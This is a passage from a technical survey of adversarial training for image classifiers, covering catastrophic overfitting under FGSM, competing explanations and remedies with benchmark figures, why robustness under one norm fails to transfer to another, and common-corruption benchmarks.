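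In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked the shape of the loss through such a collapse. Early in training, the loss near each image is almost a straight line, and FGSM and PGD accuracy stay close together. A few batches before the collapse, the decision boundary (the edge of the region with the correct label) starts to curl around the clean image and its FGSM example. Images between the two get a higher loss but keep the correct label. The boundary then bends further until those images are misclassified. FGSM steps over them, as in the margin example, but PGD finds them.

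In one of their runs, the first warning sign came at batch 3,775, when the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step stopped pointing the same way. FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated only around batch 3,825. With the usual 128 images per batch, both events fall in the tenth epoch, about an eighth of an epoch apart.

The network rarely recovers on its own. Once it classifies FGSM examples easily, further training on them does little to correct its errors at points between the clean inputs and those examples.

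A random start helps only up to a point. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several budgets for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. N-FGSM, a 2022 method, adds stronger noise than FGSM-RS and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. The last column shows the paper's own method.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | Adaptive ℓp-FGSM |
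|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

Plain FGSM training works well at 4/255 but fails completely at 8/255. The 35.77% for FGSM-RS at 8/255 is uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports 0.00% under 50-step PGD for that method, network and budget. The two figures can't describe the same trained networks, so FGSM-RS at 8/255 may be near the point where small differences in training determine whether it collapses.

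The collapse can mislead an architecture search. If a search trains its candidates on FGSM examples and scores them on clean and FGSM accuracy, a collapsed candidate like the final ResNet-18 above beats every stable one on both measures. The search would then favour designs that collapse early, even though their higher scores come with lower robustness.

### Why training collapses

Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed length of the FGSM step. Because FGSM examples always lie at the same distance from the original image, the network can lower its training loss by fitting images at that distance without fitting nearer ones. They call this epsilon overfitting. They took a collapsed network trained with a fixed budget, such as 8/255, and tested it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. This greater harm from a smaller perturbation is the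 second warning sign in the list above.

If this account is right, changing the step length during training should prevent the collapse, and the gradients at the two ends of the step should stop pointing in similar directions before robustness disappears. The second prediction held in the reported run at batch 3,775. The run measured alignment with PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training already computes almost everything PertAlign needs, so using it as a warning adds little computation.

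Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern to some training images and the network learns to predict a particular label whenever the pattern is present. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. On this account, the network develops a separate pathway that predicts the label from the perturbation, and uses its ordinary pathway for clean images. This would explain how FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, since the perturbed image contains an extra clue. PGD examples would lack that clue, so the network would not be robust to them.

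If the trigger account is right, erasing the features shared by perturbations for the same class should stop the collapse. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that erases these features, and FGSM-RS then finished training with 33.99% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. They also applied a treatment for backdoored networks, training for another epoch on clean images after the collapse. This restored robustness, and most versions then stayed stable in all three runs, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return.

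Some of Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit less well with the idea that the perturbations contain a pattern revealing the class. Such a pattern should separate the perturbations for different classes, but in the collapsed network they overlapped so much that the measured distance between classes was zero. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. A more direct test would be to add the perturbation computed for a cat to a photograph of a ship and check whether the network classifies the result as a cat.

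Mehouachi and Jabari look at how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels. They measure this with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

where g is the gradient, ‖g‖₁ the sum of its absolute entries and ‖g‖₂ its ordinary length. PR₁ is roughly the number of entries that matter. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 3,072 if all entries have the same size, and about 30 if 30 equal entries dominate and the rest are close to zero. The cosine of the angle between g and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/3,072). With PR₁ at 30 the angle is about 84 degrees, so FGSM moves almost at right angles to the gradient and spends most of its effort on values that hardly affect the loss.

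On this account, a collapse happens when the gradient is concentrated but the step moves every value by the full budget. Consistent with this, PR₁ dropped sharply when the collapse began, and training under ℓ2, where the step follows the gradient itself, stayed stable. But the ℓ2 budget was only 32/255, or about 0.13, whereas an FGSM step at 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. FGSM training is also stable when its budget is small, so the comparison doesn't show whether the norm or the shorter step prevented the collapse.

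Their remedy lies between the two norms. It takes a single step

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

which becomes FGSM as p grows without limit and the ℓ2 step at p = 2. The method chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. Lowering p also shortens the step for a given ε, so the same doubt applies here.

These explanations can all be partly true. If a network identifies the label from the FGSM perturbation, its loss is low at the end of the step and may be higher halfway there, which is the bend that Teymourian and colleagues describe. Each group also reports that its own remedy works, so a successful remedy is weak evidence for the explanation that inspired it. The bend in the loss looks like the most useful warning, because PertAlign fell before PGD accuracy did, whereas the participation ratio fell at about the same time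 as the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari say the link between the participation ratio and the collapse needs more experiments.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual drift of the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

### How the remedies do under AutoAttack

Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the average in their layer. They added a penalty that grows exponentially for these outliers and is close to zero for most weights. At 16/255, FGSM-RS with this penalty ended at 74.84% clean accuracy and 15.70% under AutoAttack. A variant that starts each FGSM step from perturbations saved in earlier epochs ended at 65.33% clean accuracy and 22.21% under AutoAttack. Neither collapsed in three runs. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't prevent the loss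 of robustness, and clipping the outliers left training prone to collapse again.

A stable network can still look much more robust than it is, because even 10-step PGD is a weak test at this budget. FGSM-RS with the outlier penalty had 36.21% accuracy under 10-step PGD, more than twice its AutoAttack accuracy.

Papers on fast adversarial training often use different networks and schedules, which makes their figures hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, with three random seeds each. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 include these:

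| Training method | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 55.33% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| FGSM-RS | 49.15% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 38.33% | 2,121 |
| FGSM | 42.99% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 32.46% | 2,943 |

The best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training in roughly 40% of the time. LIET, a 2025 method partly by the same researchers, removes label information during training, which is sensible if the network does learn to infer the label from the perturbation. LIET also did well on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where it narrowly beat PGD training under AutoAttack, with 19.88% against 19.77%. But NuAT fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training reached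 26.90%.

PGD would have misled anyone choosing between some of these methods. SSAT beats FGSM-RS by three points under 10-step PGD but loses by almost five under AutoAttack. Raising PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowers SSAT's accuracy by only one point, to 51.46%, so extra steps of the same attack don't expose the weakness. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across three seeds, so at least one run must have been far less robust than the others, yet its PGD accuracy varied by only about 3.5 points.

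The benchmark also makes collapses look milder than they are. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, so a network that collapses later in training is scored on its state before the collapse. That probably explains why plain FGSM training scores 37.28% in this benchmark but ended at 0.00% in the WideResNet experiments at the same budget.

Mehouachi and Jabari saw this happen when they ran their method in the benchmark. Adaptive ℓp-FGSM alone reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 1.02 times the computation of FGSM training. Adding a random start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs at the two ends of the step raised accuracy to 49.62%. As a control, they repeated the second version with an ordinary FGSM step. In one of three runs, PGD accuracy on the validation images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, but the checkpoint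 saved at epoch 33 scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two runs averaged 49.34%, almost the same as with the ℓp step. The ℓp step seems to have made training more stable without making successful runs much more robust, although three runs are few to judge by.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the FGSM step by comparing the slopes at its two ends:

α* = α₀ / (1 − r)

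Here r compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. When the loss is a straight line, r is 1 and the method takes the longest step it allows. In the margin example, the slope at δ = 1 is as steep as at δ = 0 but has the opposite sign, so r is −1. With α₀ equal to the trial step of 1, the formula gives 0.5, which is where the margin is lowest. In practice SORA uses a fixed α₀ and slopes from earlier batches, which saves a second gradient computation. It then draws a random length between zero and α* for each pixel value.

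The gain is largest on PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images. At 8/255, SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER, another recent method, each had about 1.9%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of a large photo collection, SORA had 18.56%, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 17.18% for AAER. Teymourian and colleagues ran the rival methods with settings that earlier papers had chosen for other datasets, which puts those methods at a disadvantage. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a clear loss elsewhere.

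They also removed one component at a time on PathMNIST. Removing the random lengths barely changed accuracy under 10-step PGD, from 45.56% to 45.35%, but removing the calculated step length lowered it to 17.23%. Adapting the step to the bend in the loss therefore contributed far more to robustness than the random variation did.

### When pretraining or architecture delays the collapse

The networks in these CIFAR-10 experiments started from random weights. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) instead took a Swin transformer (an image network built from attention layers) already adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained it further on smaller datasets, using plain FGSM with no safeguard against collapse.

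On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, FGSM training of all the weights was stable at 8/255. Overfitting began at 12/255 and became serious at 16/255, where the best accuracy under PGD was 10 points below that of PGD training. Training fewer weights kept FGSM stable at larger perturbations. Training only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, kept it stable up to 16/255, and training only the final classification layer kept it stable even at 32/255.

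Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting the trainable weights keeps the network from distorting its features enough to exploit FGSM. The restriction prevents the collapse but does not make FGSM a stronger attack. At a perturbation size of 32/255, the FGSM-trained classifier was stable but only about half as robust as the PGD-trained one.

At ordinary perturbation budgets, fine-tuning with FGSM gave only slightly less robustness than fine-tuning with PGD. On a dataset of dog breeds at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over four ways of fine-tuning, was 25.9% for FGSM and 26.4% for PGD. On a dataset of flowers it was 41.1% and 41.5%. These tests used 1,000 images, so differences of half a point could easily be chance. FGSM took about a quarter of the training time of PGD. Random starts and a penalty on misaligned gradients, both standard remedies for networks trained from scratch,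 did not help.

Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee this stability. In the ImageNet results that Mehouachi and Jabari list, a pretrained ResNet-50 had 25.86% accuracy under 50-step PGD after FGSM training at 4/255, but only 0.08% at 6/255. The Swin transformer's adversarial pretraining may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different architectures and datasets.

The evidence that architecture alone delays the collapse is weaker. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a close relative with reordered layers using FGSM-RS, and both ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at 8/255, and its PGD accuracy fell to almost zero, while their pretrained transformer was stable at the same budget. These two models differ in both architecture and starting weights. Zhao and Bagchi also cite other work in which transformers trained from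 scratch collapsed, so the starting weights are the more likely cause.

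## Why robustness under one norm may not carry over to another

Stronger attacks reveal networks that only seemed robust within a given perturbation set. Even a network that is robust to every perturbation in that set can still fail under another norm, because that norm allows different changes to the input.

### The shapes of the perturbation sets

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The ℓ∞ set with a budget of 8/255 is a cube centred on that point, and the usual ℓ2 set is a ball of radius 0.5 with the same centre. The ball extends past the middle of each face of the cube but stops well short of the corners, which are about 1.74 from the centre.

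The L∞ and L2 sets overlap a good deal, but neither contains the other. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 includes every perturbation that changes each value by at most about 2.3 levels. It also includes perturbations that change as many as 254 values by the full 8 levels, since 8/255 × √254 ≈ 0.5.

*Adversarial Frontiers* uses an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can use all of it by switching 12 values from 0 to 1, or by moving all 3,072 values by just under one 8-bit intensity level each. A perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, eight times that budget.

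These shapes matter because networks differ in how their sensitivity is spread over the pixels. Suppose the margin of the correct label is nearly a linear function of the pixels, with gradient g. The most that an attacker with budget ε can take off the margin is then

- ε‖g‖₁ under ℓ∞
- ε‖g‖₂ under ℓ2
- ε‖g‖∞ under ℓ1

Take two linear classifiers that both label an image correctly with a margin of 0.5. Classifier A gives all 3,072 values a weight of 0.01. Classifier B gives 16 values a weight of 0.5 and ignores the rest. The largest possible drops in margin are:

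| Classifier | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (many small weights) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| B (few large weights) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The last figure assumes that 12 of B's 16 pixel values can change by 1. A fails under ℓ∞ but withstands the other two norms, while B does the reverse, so a designer who tested only ℓ∞ would choose B.

At these budgets, which attack does more damage depends on the participation ratio PR₁, roughly the number of input values that contribute substantially to the gradient. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks do equal damage when PR₁ is about 254. The ℓ∞ attack does more damage above that, because the gradient is spread across more values, and the ℓ2 attack does more below it. PR₁ is 3,072 for A and 16 for B, so the ℓ∞ attack does more damage to A and the ℓ2 attack does more to B.

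### A task in which no classifier resists both norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data, no classifier can combine the strengths of A and B. They used a simple artificial task from earlier work on the tension between accuracy and robustness.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

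- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so one weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. Let the strong feature be correct 95% of the time, and give the attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.04 or an ℓ1 budget of 2:

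| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by 0.04. This is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, but shifting all 10,000 weak features at once moves their sum by 400. The ℓ1 attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

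The proof that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict takes four steps.

1. Let the ℓ∞ attacker shift every weak feature by 2η against the true label. Their means go from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features now look exactly like those of the opposite class. The strong feature is unchanged.
2. Let the ℓ1 attacker replace x₀ with −x₀, which costs 2. The strong feature now looks like that of the opposite class, and the weak features are unchanged.
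3. Consider an input with a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1. It may be a +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so no classifier can tell them apart.
4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs. Let b be the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, with a strong feature from class −1 and weak features from class +1. Then

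accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½(a + 1 − b)

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½(b + 1 − a)

The two accuracies add up to 1, so a classifier with 90% accuracy under one attack has 10% under the other. High accuracy under ℓ∞ requires a near 1 and b near 0, which means following the strong feature whenever it disagrees with the weak ones, while high accuracy under ℓ1 requires following the weak ones. Better attacks could only lower these accuracies.

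Average accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of perturbation types mutually exclusive. The conflict comes from the data and the budgets, so a better training method or architecture wouldn't remove it.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The features are independent given the label, and none has a strength between that of the single strong feature and the very weak ones. The budgets must also be large enough to reverse a feature completely. In one variant, Tramèr and Boneh lowered the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raised the ℓ1 budget to 3. A nonlinear classifier could then withstand both attacks on at least 65% of inputs. However, an attacker who combined two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget with one-third of the ℓ1 budget could still limit every classifier to 50% accuracy.

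Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that photographs are much more complicated than this. They suggest that networks fail on real images because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the artificial features. People can usually recognise an object after a small change of either kind, so photographs probably contain features that withstand both, but the theorem doesn't show whether networks will learn them in training.

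### The same comparison on real images

Tramèr and Boneh also trained separate networks against each perturbation type and tested each on 1,000 images. They ran several attacks per norm and counted an image as correct only if it withstood all of them. These are the MNIST results:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
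| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The ℓ∞-trained network did no better against ℓ1 perturbations than the network with standard training. Robustness carried over well between ℓ1 and ℓ2, but not from either to ℓ∞.

The ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. Testing with PGD alone would have hidden this weakness. Tramèr and Boneh traced it to the first layer, which had learned filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds a threshold such as 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't push them past the threshold, so the filters make the network robust to it. An ℓ2 attack can push pixels past the threshold, but the filters mask the gradient, which is zero below the threshold, so PGD can't determine which pixels to raise.

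On CIFAR-10, where rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels, the conflict was weaker:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ1, 2000/255 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not reported |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | not reported | 82.5% |

The ℓ1-trained network averaged about 60% across ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so one network can be fairly robust to both on these photographs at these budgets. Training on ℓ1 gave most of the ℓ∞ robustness that direct ℓ∞ training did, but training on ℓ∞ gave only a quarter of the ℓ1 robustness that direct ℓ1 training did.

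Some researchers have described the failure of ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks under other norms as overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh find the term somewhat unfair, because such a network does exactly what it was trained to do. Their objection is reasonable if the designer promised only ℓ∞ robustness. But the term fits if the designer used the ℓ∞ score to choose a network for general use, because the advantage that justified the choice disappears under other norms.

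### Five perturbation types over a range of budgets

Comparing norms at one budget each can mislead, because one budget may be harsher than another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore tested each perturbation type at six or seven budgets, each double the last, for 32 attacks in all. Besides ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, they used a JPEG attack, which limits how much the frequency components computed by JPEG compression can change, and an elastic attack, which warps the image smoothly by moving its pixels.

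They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one perturbation type at one maximum budget, and then tested the networks against the 32 attacks. Each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies aren't comparable with AutoAttack figures.

Elastic training at budgets of 4 and above generally improved accuracy under strong elastic attacks but lowered accuracy under every other type of attack. The harm appeared across a range of budgets, so an unlucky choice of one budget can't explain it.

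Kang and colleagues compared networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, at budgets from 300 to 4,800, with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, at budgets from 1 to 16, both measured in brightness levels. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but more accurate under all the others.

Geometry explains part of this. The images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 300 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.77 levels. An ℓ2 ball of radius 300 therefore contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.77 levels, and the same ratio holds for each larger pair of budgets. ℓ2 training thus allowed perturbations across most of the range of the ℓ∞ budget, along with more concentrated changes that the ℓ∞ budget excludes.

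Kang and colleagues also showed that poorly chosen budget ranges can produce false results. When they deliberately cut the ranges so that the attacks differed in strength, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. They recommend a smallest budget that barely affects training and a largest that either greatly reduces accuracy or confuses people.

### Newer measurements

Transfer remains incomplete in more recent work. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 at 0.5 and another against ℓ∞ at 8/255. They tested both under 12 attacks, some of them, such as adversarial snow, from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). The table shows a selection:

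| Test | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| ℓ2 | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| ℓ∞ | 29.38% | 50.98% |
| JPEG | 64.22% | 54.02% |
| Recolouring (ReColor) | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| Elastic | 45.13% | 51.00% |
| Snow | 24.59% | 36.79% |
| Pixel displacement (StAdv) | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| All 12 attacks | 0.10% | 1.31% |

The ℓ∞-trained network was more accurate under ℓ2 attacks, which it hadn't trained on, than under ℓ∞ attacks. The linear approximation predicts this whenever the gradient is spread over more than about 254 values, because the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 is then stronger than the ℓ2 attack. This difference in strength would also explain why the ℓ2-trained network lost so much accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

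Image size also affects transfer. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Its accuracy was 83.95% under ℓ2 attack but 7.67% under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, or eight pixel levels. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about two-thirds of a level, compared with 2.3 levels for the CIFAR-10 ball.

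*Auto-ART* (2026) found that, for ten networks from the RobustBench ranking, average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points below accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. Networks trained on ℓ∞ were consistently weakest under ℓ1. The exact gaps depend on the budgets, since a large enough ℓ1 budget would defeat any network.

### Moving pixels and changing colours

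A norm can be a poor measure of visual similarity, as spatial changes show. Shifting a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image completely changes 32 pixels, or 96 values that each move by 1. The change has an ℓ2 length of about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual budget, and an ℓ∞ length of 1, about 32 times the usual budget. A person would hardly notice the shift, but training under either norm never includes a perturbation that large.

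Tramèr and Boneh extended their artificial task to spatial attacks by arranging the features on a grid and letting the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it's hard to tell from the weak ones around it. A classifier can withstand this attack by ignoring all N positions, but it then relies entirely on weak features, which an ℓ∞ attack can reverse.

Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. For that case, Tramèr and Boneh estimated that separate classifiers can keep error below 10% under each attack, while any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, training on ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy under rotations and shifts by only 3 percentage points over standard training, and training on rotations and shifts gave no ℓ∞ robustness.

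Robustness to one spatial attack doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Both of Dai and colleagues' networks had about 50% accuracy under elastic attacks but almost 0% under StAdv, which also displaces pixels but with a different budget and rules. StAdv figures vary between training runs, and another ℓ∞-trained network in the same paper had 14.87% accuracy under StAdv.

Training a network to resist StAdv can reduce its robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ2-trained network for ten epochs on StAdv examples alone. Its StAdv accuracy rose from 2.08% to 54.50%, while its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 69.70% to 45.45% and its ℓ∞ accuracy from 28.41% to 6.09%. Ten more epochs on ℓ∞ examples brought ℓ2 accuracy back to 70.53% but cut StAdv accuracy to 11.17%.

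*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) argues that colour changes conflict with norm-bounded changes for a different reason. The argument is simplest under ℓ2, where a small perturbation with budget ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient g. A colour change can move the image in only a few directions, such as making it all slightly redder, so it can exploit only the part of g that lies in those directions. A model can therefore fully resist small colour changes only if g is perpendicular to all of those directions.

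But g must also point partly in some direction u that separates the classes, or the network couldn't classify the image. If u makes an angle θ with the colour directions, keeping g perpendicular to them multiplies its minimum length by 1/sin θ. At 30 degrees the minimum doubles, and so does the damage from a small ℓ2 perturbation. At 90 degrees, resisting colour changes doesn't increase the minimum. The argument covers only small changes, and the theorem doesn't determine θ for real networks.

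Experimental results are mixed. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues found that RAMP, a method trained on both kinds of change, had 25.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE. But Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network kept 56.27% accuracy under a recolouring attack, despite having no training on colour changes. The size of the colour change may explain much of the difference. Dai and colleagues gave the recolouring attack a small fixed budget, whereas ACE shifts colours across the whole image and can produce large changes in every norm.

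### When robustness does carry over

When one perturbation set contains another, a network that withstands every change in the larger set also withstands every change in the smaller one, but the reverse is not guaranteed. The simplest case is different budgets under the same norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network at all of them with 20-step PGD. The network trained at 8/255 had 43.10% accuracy at that budget and 75.82% at 2/255. The network trained at 2/255 had only slightly higher accuracy at 2/255, 79.28%, and 28.68% at 8/255.

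Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. This is fair for budgets larger than the one used in training, but less so for smaller ones, where the main drawback of training at 8/255 was that clean accuracy was 11 points lower than with standard training. Some robustness also transferred to larger budgets, as training at 1/255 gave 20.50% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 0.00% for standard training.

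When two perturbation sets only partly overlap, robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other, but they often share enough harmful changes for training on one to help with the other. The features a network learns can also help outside the overlap. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, the ℓ1 budget covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65 levels, yet the ℓ1-trained network had 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 levels.

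Dai and colleagues derived a condition that doesn't require the sets to overlap at all. For each attack, measure the furthest it can move the network's output scores from their values on the clean image, and call these distances D₁ and D₂. Then

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M × (average of D₁ + D₂) + a sampling term

where M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of test images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network must perform similarly under both. Training against ℓ∞ tends to keep one of these distances small but places no direct limit on the other. A designer can't use the bound to vouch for a network under a new attack without first finding out how far that attack moves its scores.

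Even when robustness partly transfers between norms, the ranking of two architectures may change. After ℓ∞ training, NERO-Net scored below NSGA-Net under ℓ∞ but ten points above it under ℓ2, so a designer choosing between them would need to know which norm matters.

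## Why resistance to attacks does not ensure resistance to common corruptions

An attack alters an image to harm one particular network, whereas fog, camera shake and JPEG compression damage a photograph in the same way regardless of which network classifies it. A network chosen or trained for accuracy under attack may be no more accurate than an ordinary network on such photographs, and on some it does worse.

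### The standard corruption test

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

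ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the dataset. CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four others for tuning.

They score a network on each corruption c by its corruption error:

CE(c) = (network's error on c, summed over severities) / (AlexNet's error on c, summed over severities)

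Some corruptions are harder than others, so a network's error on each corruption is divided by that of AlexNet, an early image network. The mean of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. A second version subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this version, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did.

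Many papers report average accuracy instead of mean corruption error (mCE), and the two scores can disagree. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that an adversarially trained network averaged 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 77% for a standard network. Yet its mCE was worse, at 108 against the standard network's baseline of 100, because mCE gives heavy weight to added errors on corruptions that the standard network handles well. On shot noise, the adversarially trained network cut the error from 32% to 17%, for a corruption error of 53. On brightness, it raised the error only from 5% to 13%, but its corruption error was 255.

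Measured robustness also depends on which corruptions are tested. Seven of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are noises or blurs, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that occlusions, shifts and rotations are missing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so averages from different papers may not be comparable.

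Even the file format of the test images can change a network's score. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the most severe Gaussian noise themselves, but 10% on the published files, which also have light JPEG compression.

### A worst case and an average

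The two kinds of robustness ask for different things:

- **Attacks:** the share of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget
- **Corruptions:** the share of images for which f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions c

Here f(x) is the label the network predicts. Under the first measure, an image counts as a failure if even one δ causes an error, however rare such changes are. The second measure allows rare failures but covers much larger changes.

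A small ℓ∞ budget excludes most of the changes caused by common corruptions. If a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the black pixel beside a sharp edge between black and white rises by 85 brightness levels, more than ten times the usual budget of 8. A thin fog that mixes 20% white into every pixel raises a black pixel by 51 levels.

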